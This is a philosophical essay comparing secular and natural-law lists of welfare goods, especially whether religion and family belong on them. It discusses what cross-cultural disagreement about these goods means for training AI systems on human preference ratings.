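# Cross-cultural disagreement about what makes a life go well, and what it means for teaching AI human values

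## Welfare, lists of goods and value learning

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what it consists in. Many now hold an objective-list theory, the view that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. They disagree about which things belong on the list, and critics say that the lists written by philosophers in Europe and North America give too little weight to family, religion and community.

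The dispute now matters in practice because companies train AI systems partly on people's judgments about which answers are better, and many people then ask those systems for advice about their own lives. A woman offered a better job abroad might ask an AI system whether to take it, when going would mean leaving her congregation and her ageing parents, who live nearby. It is hard to give her a useful answer without some view of what makes a life go better, and people from different countries, as well as many from the same neighbourhood, would advise her differently.

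### Welfare, morality and happiness

Welfare differs from other kinds of value because it concerns what is good *for* someone. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is good, but it is not good *for* the painting, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry. Giving money to charity may be morally good and good for the recipients, but it is still an open question whether it is good for the giver. Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, illustrates the distinction with the complaint that nice guys finish last. Even if virtue always benefited the virtuous person, as many ancient philosophers thought, being a good person and having a good life would be two different things.

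The two questions are fairly easy to separate in the case of the woman with the job offer. Whether she owes it to her parents to stay is a moral question, while whether a life near them would be better for her is a question about welfare. Someone could think both that she has a duty to stay and that staying will make her life much worse. People who give advice often don't distinguish the two questions, which makes it hard to tell from the advice alone what they think is good for her.

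Happiness is easier to confuse with welfare, because the word can mean a passing feeling, contentment with one's life as a whole or, as some philosophers have used it, welfare itself. Here it means the feeling or the contentment, which is roughly what psychologists ask about in their questionnaires. Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, separates the question of what happiness is from the question of what ultimately benefits a person. Happiness may be the only thing that ultimately benefits anyone, but that is a substantive claim about welfare and needs an argument.

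A welfare good makes a life better in itself, while an instrumental good, such as money, benefits a person only by bringing about other goods. Heathwood observes that self-help books tell people to marry, exercise and stay in touch with friends. This may be excellent advice, but it leaves open why these things are good for people, and a chain of instrumental goods has to end in something good in itself. The higher salary abroad is an instrumental good. The congregation is harder to classify, because it may benefit the woman only by giving her company and a quiet hour each week, or worship may be good for her in itself. Much of the disagreement over lists of goods is about cases like this.

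### Three theories and a survey of philosophers

Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. On the simplest version, Jeremy Bentham's, only the intensity and duration of an experience count, so friendship and knowledge are good only instrumentally, because people enjoy them. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its users a lifetime of any experiences they liked while they believed it was all real. Many people think that plugging in would be a mistake, which suggests they want more from life than to feel a certain way. Hedonists can reply that this intuition is useful but inaccurate, because people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it and so are better off believing that other things matter.

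Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists adopted this view because choices reveal preferences, whereas pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people. But people sometimes want things out of ignorance. In a standard example, an orphan who has trained as a monk from early childhood can stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of the alternatives, yet it seems possible that he would have been better off outside. Desire theorists can reply that what matters is what people would want if they had all the facts. Critics then cite John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who has all the facts and wants above everything to count the blades of grass at Harvard. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her, while others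 conclude that wanting something does not make it good.

Objective-list theorists usually agree with hedonists that pleasure benefits people. According to *The Elements of Well-Being*, they disagree over whether welfare has one element or several. Some objective-list theorists, the perfectionists, think that every item belongs on the list because it develops human nature. Others think the items need no common explanation. Heathwood illustrates the main objection to objective-list theories with a man who finds intellectual activity completely hollow and is happy doing carpentry and playing softball. It is hard to believe that his life would go better for him if he studied organic chemistry without any interest in it. This objection leads some philosophers to a hybrid theory, on which friendship or knowledge benefits a person only if that person also enjoys it or wants it.

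A hedonist advising the woman would ask which life she would enjoy more. A desire theorist would ask which she would want if she knew both lives well. A list theorist would compare what each life contains and might conclude that she would be better off near her family, even if she would be a little less cheerful there and would rather live elsewhere. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications, so a philosopher can think that she is choosing the worse life and also that the choice is hers and nobody may push her to change it.

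Among academic philosophers, or at least those who work in English, list theories are much more popular than the alternatives. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, roughly 970 people answered the question on well-being. Of these, 53% accepted or leaned toward an objective list, 19% desire satisfaction, and 13% hedonism or another view on which only experience counts, while 20% gave some other answer. (Respondents could endorse more than one view, so the figures add up to more than 100%; 50% endorsed only the objective list.) When the same survey asked about the experience machine, 77% would not enter it and 13% would. This is weaker evidence against hedonism than it looks, since a person might refuse for the sake of a family outside and still think that life in the machine would be better for him.

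The survey's organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 finished it, and 1,004 of those worked in the United States. Outside six English-speaking countries, the organisers invited only people who publish in English. They included no questions from non-Western traditions because they could not find any that enough respondents would know and that suited a multiple-choice format. Among the respondents, 67% accepted or leaned toward atheism and 19% accepted or leaned toward theism. The 53% is good evidence that English-language philosophers take list theories seriously, but the survey did not ask what belongs on a list. A profession with this make-up could well overlook goods that the woman's congregation would name first.

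### Differences of list, weight and form

*Cultural differences and philosophical accounts of well-being* argues that some psychologists have been too quick to conclude from cultural variation that there is no universal notion of well-being. Cultural differences do not undermine attempts to explain what it means for something to be good for a person. They do bear on the separate question of which things are good for people, though less directly than one might assume.

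Cultures can differ about what makes a life good in at least three ways. They can differ in list, which is the set of goods they count at all. They can count the same goods but differ in weight, which is how much each good counts against the others. They can also agree on the goods and their weights but differ in form, which is how people live out a good. For example, friendship may mean a few close friends in one place and a wide network of kin in another. Without closer study, all three look like differences of list.

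Two advisers can use the same list of goods and still give opposite advice if they weight the goods differently. Suppose, crudely, that the job abroad would add three units of achievement to the woman's life and take away two units of family life. An adviser who gives both goods a weight of one gets 3 − 2 = 1 and tells her to go. An adviser who gives family life a weight of two gets 3 − (2 × 2) = −1 and tells her to stay.

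Nobody has such units. Heathwood notes that a complete list theory needs some principle for comparing its goods, and that some philosophers doubt there is any fact about how they compare. T. M. Scanlon thought no theory was likely to supply such a principle, because so much depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that people do weigh the parts of their own welfare against each other, for example when considering a highly paid job far from friends and family. This seems right, but it shows only that people make these comparisons, not that there is a correct way to make them.

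A questionnaire can easily make people who give the same goods different weights look as if they have different lists of goods. If it asks for the three most important things in life, the answers leave out whatever a respondent would rank fourth. A better question would be whether more of a particular good would improve a life at all if everything else stayed the same. Someone who answers "yes, a little" has the good on their list but gives it a low weight, while someone who answers "no" doesn't have it on their list.

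There is some evidence that groups with different priorities still have a good deal in common. In *Value hierarchies across cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) found striking differences in groups' priorities but a similar average ordering of values in samples from 13 nations and among schoolteachers in 56. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or more with the shared one. However, people's values are not the same as their views about what benefits a person, and even with a correlation that high, two values can change places, which can be enough to reverse the advice about the job.

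Nussbaum's *Non-Relative Virtues* (1987) is the most useful guide to differences of form. Its subject is virtue, but the method carries over. Following Aristotle, Nussbaum starts from an unavoidable part of life, such as the prospect of death or the company of other people, and treats the views of different societies as competing answers to one question. Some of these answers turn out to be compatible. Friends in England and in ancient Athens had different customs about visiting, but both sets of customs fit a general account of friendship that includes mutual benefit and goodwill, enjoyment of each other, a shared conception of the good and some kind of living together. Relationships with cousins and in-laws can fit it too, but a researcher who counted only close friends outside the family would record a person with forty such relatives as lonely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's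 entry *Moral Relativism* (2004) mentions a contrast between moral diversity and strict disagreement. Differences of form, such as those between English and Athenian visiting customs, are diversity in that sense.

One can abuse this move, because any disagreement will vanish if the description is vague enough. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral relativism* (1998) attributes a version of this worry to Michael Walzer: societies may all forbid killing the innocent and still vary a good deal in whom they count as innocent. Similarly, if "friendship" covers every human tie, agreement that friendship is good is trivial. Nussbaum's conditions give some protection because they exclude some ties, such as a kin network that ran on obligation, with no goodwill or enjoyment in it.

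Nussbaum worries more about the objection that culture shapes experiences themselves, as well as people's views about them, so people who seem to disagree about bodily desire or the fear of death may not be talking about the same thing. She concedes that nobody sees these experiences without some cultural interpretation. But she answers that people from different parts of the world do discuss hunger or fair distribution as though they faced the same problem, and that these discussions usually work.

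The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that much moral diversity may come from religious and metaphysical beliefs, or from applying the same values under different conditions. The same could be true of disagreement about welfare. A believer and an atheist might agree that closeness to God would be good for a person if God existed. Two families might care equally about security in old age, but one lives in a country with good pensions and the other in a country where old people depend on their children. Relativists reply that such explanations fail for some disputes, such as those over eating animals or the moral status of the foetus. Those disputes are about morality, and whether any dispute about welfare is as hard to explain this way probably depends on the good in question.

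### Value learning

Value learning means building AI systems that infer what people value from their choices, ratings or statements. In the most familiar version, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, many thousands of times. A second model, the reward model, learns from these picks to predict which answers people will prefer, and it gives each new answer a score. The developers then train the AI system to produce answers that score well. Nobody has to write down what makes a life go well, but the system still acquires something like a view on it, because the people who compared the answers had views.

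So it matters whose judgments the developers collect. Suppose one answer encourages the woman to take the job and fly home for the holidays, and another encourages her to stay and look for something nearer. If most raters come from places where grown children routinely move away, and they prefer the first answer, the reward model will score answers like it more highly. The system will then tend to give everybody the same advice, including a woman whose neighbours would nearly all have told her to stay. Recruiting the raters from her neighbourhood instead would tilt everyone else's advice towards staying. A system can ask about her circumstances first, and raters may well reward it for asking, but it still needs some way to weigh her reply.

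A pick also carries very little information. If the orphan monk were a rater, he would choose the monastery every time, and the reward model could not detect that he had never considered the garden. Better-informed raters pose a subtler problem, because they can make the same pick for different reasons. One prefers "stay" because he thinks worship is good for the woman in itself. A second gives family life a great deal of weight, a third assumes that her friends are in the congregation, and a fourth thinks she owes it to her parents, whatever it does to her own life. The reward model gets the same data point from all of them, so the system may give the same advice to someone whose parents are dead and whose friends have all moved away.

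## Short secular lists of goods

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, gave objective-list theories their name. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) suggested that the goods on such a list might include knowledge, being morally good, using one's reason, developing one's abilities, appreciating what is truly beautiful, and having children and bringing them up well. The bad things might include being betrayed or deceived. Parfit did not defend the list or the theory. He ended by describing a hybrid theory, whose goods include mutual love and have little or no value for a person who does not want them.

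Later philosophers defended the theory and wrote their own lists. Thomas Hurka listed five goods in *The Best Things in Life* (2011), a book for general readers, and Kraut raised some sharp objections in a review of it. Fletcher (2013) proposed six goods in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, and Rice (2013) gave five as examples in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well‐Being*. Brad Hooker argued for exactly five in *The Elements of Well-Being*.

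| Good | Parfit's examples | Hurka | Fletcher | Rice | Hooker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | — | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Knowledge | yes | yes | no: achievement and virtue cover it | yes, if meaningful | yes, if important |
| Achievement | — | yes | yes | yes | yes, if significant |
| Autonomy | — | — | — | yes | yes |
| Virtue or moral goodness | yes | yes | yes | — | no: it counts as an achievement |
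| Friendship or love | only in the hybrid theory | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Beauty | yes | — | — | — | perhaps, as a kind of knowledge |
| Having children and being a good parent | yes | — | — | — | — |
| Religion | — | — | — | — | — |
| Other items | rational activity, developing one's abilities | — | happiness, self-respect | — | — |

A dash means that the author does not name the item, but not necessarily that the author rejects it. Hurka allows that there may be more goods than his five, and Fletcher had no space to test autonomy, love or aesthetic appreciation.

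### Comparing two lives

Hooker tests each candidate for his list by imagining two lives for one person that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of the candidate good. He then asks which life would be better for that person. If the extra amount makes no difference, the candidate is not a welfare good. If the life with more of it is better, the improvement may be due to some other good that accompanies it, so Hooker adds the candidate to his list only if the other explanations fail.

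Hooker describes an amateur sleuth who spends the last five years of her life trying to find out how a child disappeared, and who dies believing, wrongly, that she has solved the case. We can compare this with a life that feels exactly the same to her but in which she is right. If the second life seems better for her, pleasure can't be the reason, because she enjoys both equally. Achievement is an obvious explanation, but she also knows something important in the second life, so the explanation might be knowledge instead. To rule out knowledge, we can suppose that in both lives she dies thinking she has failed, but in one of them the police have secretly solved the case from her notes. If that life still seems better for her, achievement probably belongs on the list in its own right.

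The comparison does not show whether failure is itself bad for her or only means that her life lacks something good. In *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being*, Rice argues for the second view. He holds that failed projects, false beliefs and unhealthy relationships can have bad effects or block real goods, but do not directly lower anyone's welfare.

The result of this procedure can depend on who judges which life is better, even though the procedure looks neutral. Hooker reports what seems correct to him and expects his readers to agree, and most of them probably will agree about the sleuth. Suppose that two lives contain the same friendships, pleasures and achievements, but one also contains regular worship. A philosopher with no religion might see no difference between them, while a member of the congregation that the woman with the job offer would have to leave might see a large one.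 Both would have followed the method correctly. Fletcher rightly says that such comparisons give only defeasible evidence, but this does not settle whose reactions count as evidence. Since most English-language philosophers lean toward atheism, the published verdict is likely to be that worship adds nothing.

Rice appeals to ordinary people's considered judgments. *Objective List Theory of Well-Being as an Explanatory Theory* (Dos Santos, 2015) explains why this is attractive: people can give reasons for their judgments, and others can examine them. Many would say that a loving relationship is good for someone because the love is mutual, not because the relationship is pleasant. Dos Santos warns that these judgments can still be partial or wrong, and so wants each proposed good to meet further conditions, such as being more than a means to something else. Relying on ordinary people's judgments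 is fairer to the congregation than relying on philosophers' intuitions, provided that its members are consulted.

### The disputed items

All four later authors list pleasure, though Hurka does so without much enthusiasm. He imagines a world that contains nothing but intense, mindless pleasure, like that of eating chocolate, and finds it only somewhat good, whereas a world of equally intense torture would be very bad. The philosopher Joseph Raz denies that passing pleasures, such as the sight of a rose, improve a life at all unless they fit the person's wider pursuits. Hooker answers with the example of Ajay, who discovers a drink that he can savour each night before bed and is surely a little better off for it. That is hard to deny in Ajay's case, but Fletcher mentions a more awkward one, an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul or angering his god. Anyone who lists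 pleasure has to say that pleasure, considered by itself, would be good for him too.

Hooker's definition of autonomy, which may look like the most Western item in the table, is less demanding than one might expect. A person has autonomy to the extent that she has a variety of important options, her choices reflect her own value judgments, and she has considered those judgments at least once. If the woman with the job offer thinks it over and stays for her parents' sake, she is as autonomous as if she had left. The orphan monk who has never imagined life outside the monastery is less autonomous than she is. Hooker argues that extra autonomy brings failures as well as successes, including ruined friendships and missed pleasures, so two lives can differ in autonomy but be equal in every other good, and the more autonomous one still seems better to him.

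Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, also lists autonomy, but he allows that some people, for cultural or individual reasons, lack the confidence to make their own decisions. He thinks autonomy may be worth less to them, though they can learn to appreciate it with support. This concession is odd, because a person who lets her grandmother decide may be confident and simply think her grandmother has better judgment.

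The authors are more evenly divided over virtue. Hurka asks readers to compare two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure, one in which everyone is selfish and one in which people are somewhat benevolent. Most of us would choose to create the benevolent world, and he concludes that benevolence is good for benevolent people. Kraut objects that benevolence could make a world better without benefiting the benevolent person, since it may be good only because it is the right way to feel. The objection seems correct, and it is a reason to prefer Hooker's question, which is about the person from the start.

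Hooker finds the answer unclear for virtue, so he uses what he calls the sympathy test. People feel sorry for someone who has no friends or no pleasure, and this makes sense only if they think the lack makes that life worse for the person. Hooker says they do not feel sorry for people who fail to live morally. Blame might prevent sympathy, but people often blame and pity the same person, so he tentatively leaves virtue off his list. *The Objective Value of Appreciating Beauty and Living Morally*, a reply to Hooker, accepts his five goods and argues for adding the two in its title. Not everyone shares Hooker's reaction. Parents whose son has grown up cruel may pity him for it, however rich and popular he is, and by Hooker's reasoning they must think virtue would be good for him.

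Fletcher leaves knowledge off his list to avoid counting one benefit twice. He suggests that when knowledge seems to benefit someone, the real benefit is that she has achieved something she set out to learn or has exercised an intellectual virtue. Hooker's essay contains a good counterexample: people sometimes stumble on important wisdom they never looked for. This is hardly an achievement, yet it seems to make their lives better. Fletcher could reply that recognising wisdom found by chance takes some virtue, but this will not cover every case.

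The authors who list knowledge as a good disagree about which knowledge matters most. Hurka scores knowledge by how much it explains. If four facts are worth one unit each, a law that explains all four is worth five units, one for itself and one for each fact. Kraut points out that this puts theoretical physicists far ahead of a historian who writes a biography of Hitler. Hooker agrees with Hurka that deep and general knowledge is better than trivia, but ranks important self-knowledge above physics and biology.

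The dispute about achievement is similar. Hurka gives more value to complicated plans than to simple ones, and more to plans that affect many people for a long time. On his view the goal itself can be pointless, so an entrepreneur who launches a soft drink nobody needs still has a valuable achievement if the project was hard enough. Kraut thinks this has silly consequences. It would make being mayor of Los Angeles better for a person than being mayor of Chicago, other things being equal, and it would make carefully demolishing every building in the world a great achievement. Hurka's scale would also seem to give a low score to looking after two ageing parents, which may be very hard but affects few people. Reichlin, by contrast, names becoming a good parent as an aim that can greatly affect a person's welfare. So two advisers can both list achievement as a good and still disagree about whether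 the woman would achieve more abroad or at home.

### Family, religion and community

Parfit's examples include children but not friends, and the later lists include friends but not children. None of the five mentions religion or community.

The later lists can still include the good that families do people. Rice's heading, loving relationships, plainly covers relatives. Reichlin lists friendship together with other affective relationships, including good relations with parents and siblings. He notes that some people never mention their family as part of their welfare until experience or a conversation makes them see that it is. Hooker's heading is friendship, but he describes a woman who for years resents a relationship she did not choose, then realises that it was among the most significant things in her life. He thinks it was benefiting her even while she resented it. Hooker doesn't say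 who the other person is, but a difficult mother or sister would fit better than a friend, because people can usually drop their friends.

Reichlin mentions religion only as an example of a disputed item, alongside play and virtue. Fletcher uses community as a warning. If the only welfare goods were things like living in a certain kind of community, filling certain social roles or doing certain work, people who had these things would count as well off even if they loathed them, which Fletcher finds intolerable. His own six goods avoid the problem because each involves some positive attitude; for example, nobody can have a friend without caring about the friend. His objection is a good one against a list that contains only community and social roles. It is much weaker against adding community to his own list, especially if belonging to a community, like friendship, partly consists in caring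 about the other members.

The best reason for leaving community off is that a short list already covers it. The woman's congregation gives her friends, the pleasure of singing and perhaps the achievement of keeping a food bank running. Suppose her friends there are worth three units of welfare and the rest is worth two, for a total of five. If we add "community" to the list, and its value to her consists in those same friends, their three units count twice and the total rises to eight, though her life has not improved. The longer list therefore exaggerates the welfare of anyone who meets their friends through an organisation. Hooker reasons similarly when he classes moral living as an achievement, and he suggests that appreciating beauty, if beauty is objective, is a kind of knowledge.

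General headings also make it easier to respect the different forms a good can take. A list that includes having children implies that a nun's life lacks something good, but the more general "loving relationships" is a good she can find in her convent.

However, the argument from double counting works only if the general goods on a list capture all the value of the specific ones, and Hooker offers a way to test this. He imagines Frieda, who has stayed friends for decades with the moody and self-destructive Markus. Their friendship is clearly an achievement for her, but Hooker argues that friendship should still be listed separately, because each good benefits a person less as they get more of it. Someone with many achievements would gain little from one more but a great deal from a first friendship, so friendship must be more than a kind of achievement.

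The same argument seems to work for family. A person with twenty close friends may gain little from another but a great deal from a first child, even if the child brings no more pleasure or achievement than the friend would. That suggests Parfit's entry deserved to stay. But Hooker's argument may justify adding too many goods to the list. A scientist with many discoveries might gain more from writing her first good poem than from another discovery, and few people would conclude that poetry needs its own place on the list. A large first gain may show only that variety is good for people. Any benefit of worship beyond the friends and the singing would presumably have to do with God, which is why some natural-law philosophers count religion as a basic good.

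### What is good and why it is good

Heathwood asks list theorists what makes these items, and no others, belong on the list. If they have no answer, their lists look arbitrary, and a reader may suspect that the lists only reflect what professors enjoy.

Fletcher distinguishes enumerative theories of welfare, which list what is good for people, from explanatory theories, which explain why it is good for them. He compares the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts, with the divine-command theory, which explains what makes acts wrong. Hedonism is an enumerative theory with one item, while the desire theory is explanatory, since it holds that something is good for a person because she wants it. In Parfit's example, a desire theorist thinks that being deceived is bad for people because they don't want it, while a list theorist thinks they don't want it because it is bad for them. The two might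 agree about every actual case. Similarly, if one person says that worship is good for the woman because she wants it, and another says that it would be good for her even if she didn't, only the second has put worship on an objective list.

Fletcher answers the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that every explanation stops somewhere. A hedonist cannot say much about why pleasure is good for people, and a desire theorist has the same trouble explaining why getting what one wants is good. Rice argues that there is no conceptual reason to prefer a theory with one underlying good to a theory with several, and that list theorists can arrive at a fairly determinate list. Dos Santos thinks that each good can have its own explanation, even if no single explanation covers them all.

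These are good replies to the complaint that the theory does not explain why its goods are good, but they help less in deciding which goods to list. Someone whose list included worship, children and honouring one's ancestors could also say that explanation has to stop somewhere.

Reichlin therefore looks for a common feature that would also serve as a test, and he proposes desirability. A good is desirable if it meets five conditions:

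1. Most people want it most of the time.
2. Most people who get it welcome it, even if they had not wanted it before.
3. The satisfaction it gives is lasting.
4. People who have overlooked its benefit can come to appreciate it.
5. People miss it deeply when they lose it, even if they hardly noticed it while they had it.

Revenge fails the third condition, since people may long for it but the satisfaction soon fades. Reichlin doubts that pleasure as such passes either. Health passes easily, because people who take it for granted learn its value when they fall ill. His final list has six goods: affective relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. He treats people's desires as evidence that these things are good, not as what makes them good.

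This improves on consulting one's intuitions, because we can find out what people want and what they miss. But Reichlin relies mostly on what he takes to be common experience, and he never applies the conditions to religion. Religion might meet them fairly well among believers, since many of them want it and find lasting satisfaction in it, and some who lose their faith miss it for the rest of their lives. Whether religion meets the conditions overall may depend on whether "most people" means most Europeans or most of humanity.

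Perfectionists appeal to human nature. On one version, developing the features that are essential to human beings or distinctive of them is fundamentally good for people. This is why, on one reading of Aristotle, the best life is one of contemplation. Perfectionism can also explain why a game might be good for its players when its goal, such as getting a puck into a net, is not worth much. Kraut suggests that hockey and chess can be good for players because they perfect capacities of the human mind and body. Reichlin objects that traditional perfectionists rely on a contested metaphysics, tend to hold up a single ideal life for everyone, and often look for something that only human beings have. But he also says that friendship and knowledge are good for us because we are social and rational animals, so he is closer to the perfectionists than his objections suggest.

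Human nature does not obviously support a short secular list, though. People reason and plan, but they also spend many years raising their children, and in nearly every known society they have held ceremonies for their dead. A perfectionist who counts reasoning and leaves out the rest has to explain why, and people are likely to disagree about that explanation in much the same way as they disagree about the list.

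## Natural-law lists that include religion and family

Natural-law theorists also base welfare on human nature, and most of them list religion. They hold that morality rests on what fulfils human beings, which anyone can discover by reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002) lists life, procreation, knowledge, social life and reasonable conduct among the goods mentioned by Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian central to the tradition. Many modern natural-law theorists are Catholics, but they do not argue from scripture. Church Life Journal's *Human Flourishing, Morality, and God* makes the usual claim that people can know the natural law without knowing that God exists.

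### Asking why until the reasons run out

Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987), in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, look for what they call basic goods, which give a person a reason to act without any further reason behind them. Their method is to ask "Why are you doing that?" and to keep asking. Someone who enters a contest wants to win it, but winning needs a further reason, such as what she could do with the prize, so it is an instrumental good. Someone who goes to the doctor wants to get better, and if we ask why, "to be healthy" is a complete answer. People do stop deliberating and act, so the reasons cannot go on for ever. Grisez and colleagues think they always end in one or more of seven categories:

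1. Life, including health, safety and having children.
2. Knowledge and the experience of beauty.
3. Skilful work and play.
4. Harmony with other people, from neighbourliness to friendship.
5. Inner peace.
6. Harmony between one's judgments, choices and conduct.
7. Harmony with God, the gods or some other more-than-human source of meaning and value.

Having children falls under the category of life, and most of the rest of family life falls under harmony with other people, so family has no category of its own. Religion is the seventh category and is defined very broadly. It covers prayer to one god or many, and attempts to live in accord with an impersonal order that is more than human.

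In the last four categories, a person's own choices are part of the good. A baby can be healthy without choosing anything, but friendship requires choice. The Religious Freedom Institute's *A Rational Case for Religious Freedom* (2016) concludes that religion, like friendship, is worthless unless people choose it freely. So a philosopher can list religion as a good without wanting the state to pressure anyone to practice it.

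Grisez and colleagues also leave out several goods that secular philosophers list. They think that pleasure moves people but gives them no reason to act, and that freedom to do as one pleases is valuable only as a means to other goods. They argue that self-respect, which Fletcher lists, depends on other goods, so an alcoholic who has lost it can recover it only by regaining his health and moral integrity.

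The method is appealing because it starts from what people do, but the result depends on who answers. Suppose we ask the woman with the job offer why she goes to church every Sunday. She might stop at "to worship God", or she might go on to mention the calm or the company, which would put churchgoing under inner peace or harmony with others. If we ask her brother why he works such long hours, he might stop at "money" or "our family's good name", and Grisez and colleagues would have to say that he stopped too soon. They hold that the basic goods are self-evident, so anyone who understands what knowledge or friendship is can see that it is worth pursuing. Appealing to self-evidence doesn't help much when two people stop at different answers and each finds their own self-evident.

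### The argument from anthropology

A self-evident claim can't be proved, but Grisez and colleagues think it can be defended by showing how well it fits with everything else we know. One of their defences is that anthropologists can study any culture and find its members keeping themselves alive, handing on knowledge, and trying to live in peace with each other and in harmony with some more-than-human source of meaning. Cultures do these things in very different ways, but an outsider can recognise them. Grisez and colleagues argue that this makes sense if all cultures start from the same basic goods, and would be inexplicable if culture determined all human values.

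This is good evidence that people everywhere share some tendencies, but it does not show that the tendencies lead them to anything good. An anthropologist who studies blood feuds has to recognise revenge without having to think that it benefits anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the same difficulty about power and prestige, which people seem to pursue at least as much as beauty or theoretical knowledge, though natural-law theorists do not list them. Grisez and colleagues could reply that people want power only for the sake of other things. But many people seem to want prestige for its own sake, and the reply also relies on asking "why?" rather than on anthropological evidence.

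People might also pursue something everywhere because it is useful everywhere. David (2025), in *Should the State Still Protect Religion qua Religion?*, disputes the legal philosopher Brian Leiter's view that religion matters to people because it makes suffering and death easier to bear. If Leiter's explanation is complete, comfort may be the real good and religion only one way to get it.

Natural-law theorists therefore need a way to get from what people pursue to what benefits them. Some say that people who reflect on their own pursuit of knowledge or friendship see directly that these things are good. Others start from a theory of human nature, and then need further principles to connect it to claims about what is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests combining the two approaches so that the theory of human nature could exclude tendencies like the craving for prestige,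 but this would work only if people agreed on the theory.

The anthropological evidence still carries some weight. If people in nearly every known society have worshipped, a philosopher who leaves worship off the list ought to explain why so many of them were wrong about its value, or valued it only for its effects. Leiter has such an explanation, but philosophers who defend short secular lists mostly don't address the question. In *Beyond Equal Liberty*, Moschella thinks that belief in a higher power is pervasive, but admits that her point applies most strongly to Western cultures and that scholars dispute whether Buddhism is theistic. She relies more on religiosity in a broader sense, which she takes to be universal.

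### Which lists include religion and family

Finnis included religion in his list in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) and added marriage in 1996. Other natural-law philosophers, including Murphy, Chappell and Gómez-Lobo, wrote their own lists. Oderberg compares several of these lists with his own in *Estructura y contenido del bien*, an essay translated from English, and is pleasantly surprised by how far they agree. All of them include life, knowledge, friendship and the experience of beauty, but they agree less about religion and family.

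| List | Religion | Family | Goods besides the four that all share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnis (1980) | yes | — | play, practical reasonableness |
| Grisez and colleagues (1987) | yes | — (having children is part of life) | work and play, inner peace, integrity |
| Finnis (1996) | yes | marriage | play, self-integration, authenticity, practical reasonableness, justice (roughly) |
| Chappell (1998) | contemplation of God, if God exists | — | pleasure, health, reason, fairness, achievements, people, the natural world |
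| Oderberg (2000) | yes | no: it is a kind of friendship | work and play |
| Murphy (2001) | yes | — | community (with friendship), work and play, excellence in agency, inner peace, happiness |
| Gómez-Lobo (2002) | — | yes | work and play, integrity |

A dash means that the list has no separate item.

Some of these differences are about how finely to divide the same goods. Oderberg asks whether people have a distinct capacity that a proposed good fulfils, and whether a more general good already explains its value. He thinks pleasure fails because people have no capacity for pleasure as such, only for the activities they enjoy. He thinks achievement fails because someone who climbs Everest is already pursuing goods such as play or beauty, and calling the climb an achievement adds nothing. He counts integrity and practical reasonableness as virtues, which are ways of pursuing goods rather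 than goods themselves. He grants that family has special values of its own, such as continuing the human race, but thinks it is good because it is a kind of friendship.

The claim about family is doubtful. A newborn does not return its mother's love as a friend would, and she usually keeps loving it even if it grows up to be someone she would never have chosen as a friend. The same reasoning could remove religion from the list. Grisez and colleagues speak of friendship with God, so someone who believes in a personal God could class religion as a kind of friendship. Moschella notes that Aristotle thought gods and humans were too unequal to be friends, but parents and infants are also unequal. Oderberg would have to show that religion fulfils a distinct capacity and family does not, and there is no agreed way to count human capacities.

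Chappell thinks that no list can be complete, because people may discover new kinds of good, as they once discovered art. Oderberg asks what human capacity could have escaped the notice of anthropologists, biologists and philosophers. That is a fair question about undiscovered goods, but a philosopher's list can also leave out a good that millions of people already know.

### Religion if there is no God

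If there is no God or other more-than-human source of meaning, nobody can be in harmony with one. Worship would then not provide this good, just as writing to an imaginary penfriend does not provide friendship. Chappell's list allows for this with the words "if God exists".

Finnis answers that it is "peculiarly important to have thought reasonably" about where the universe comes from and what it means, even if one's conclusions are agnostic or negative. David finds three levels in Finnis's account of religion. At the first, people try to discover the basic shape of reality and live accordingly. At the second, they conclude by philosophical argument that God exists, and at the third they accept a revelation. An atheist can take part in religion at the first level.

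But the first level hardly needs its own place on the list. Finding out whether God exists is a kind of knowledge, and Shea (2022), in *Value Comparability in Natural Law Ethics*, uses it as an example of especially valuable knowledge. Living by what one has found looks like the harmony between judgment and conduct in the sixth category. Religion is a distinct good because it involves harmony with something beyond human beings, which is possible only if such a thing exists. It seems best to list religion conditionally, as Chappell does, so that believers and atheists can accept the same list.

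An atheist might have decided at twenty that there was no God and been contented ever since. If she is wrong, these philosophers are committed to saying that her life lacks a good, whether or not she misses it. List theorists would say the same about a cheerful person who has no ear for music, so the claim is less insulting than it may sound. Moschella thinks that an atheist can still see the point of the search, much as someone with a shallow idea of friendship still gets something from having friends. She also thinks that many people who call themselves atheists believe in something transcendent, and quotes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who said that many millions of atheists believe in a force "greater than we are". But if feeling at one with such a force is enough, the contented atheist may already have the good of religion. In that case it might be clearer to call the good "meaning",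 as Jonathan Crowe does in a natural-law list from 2019.

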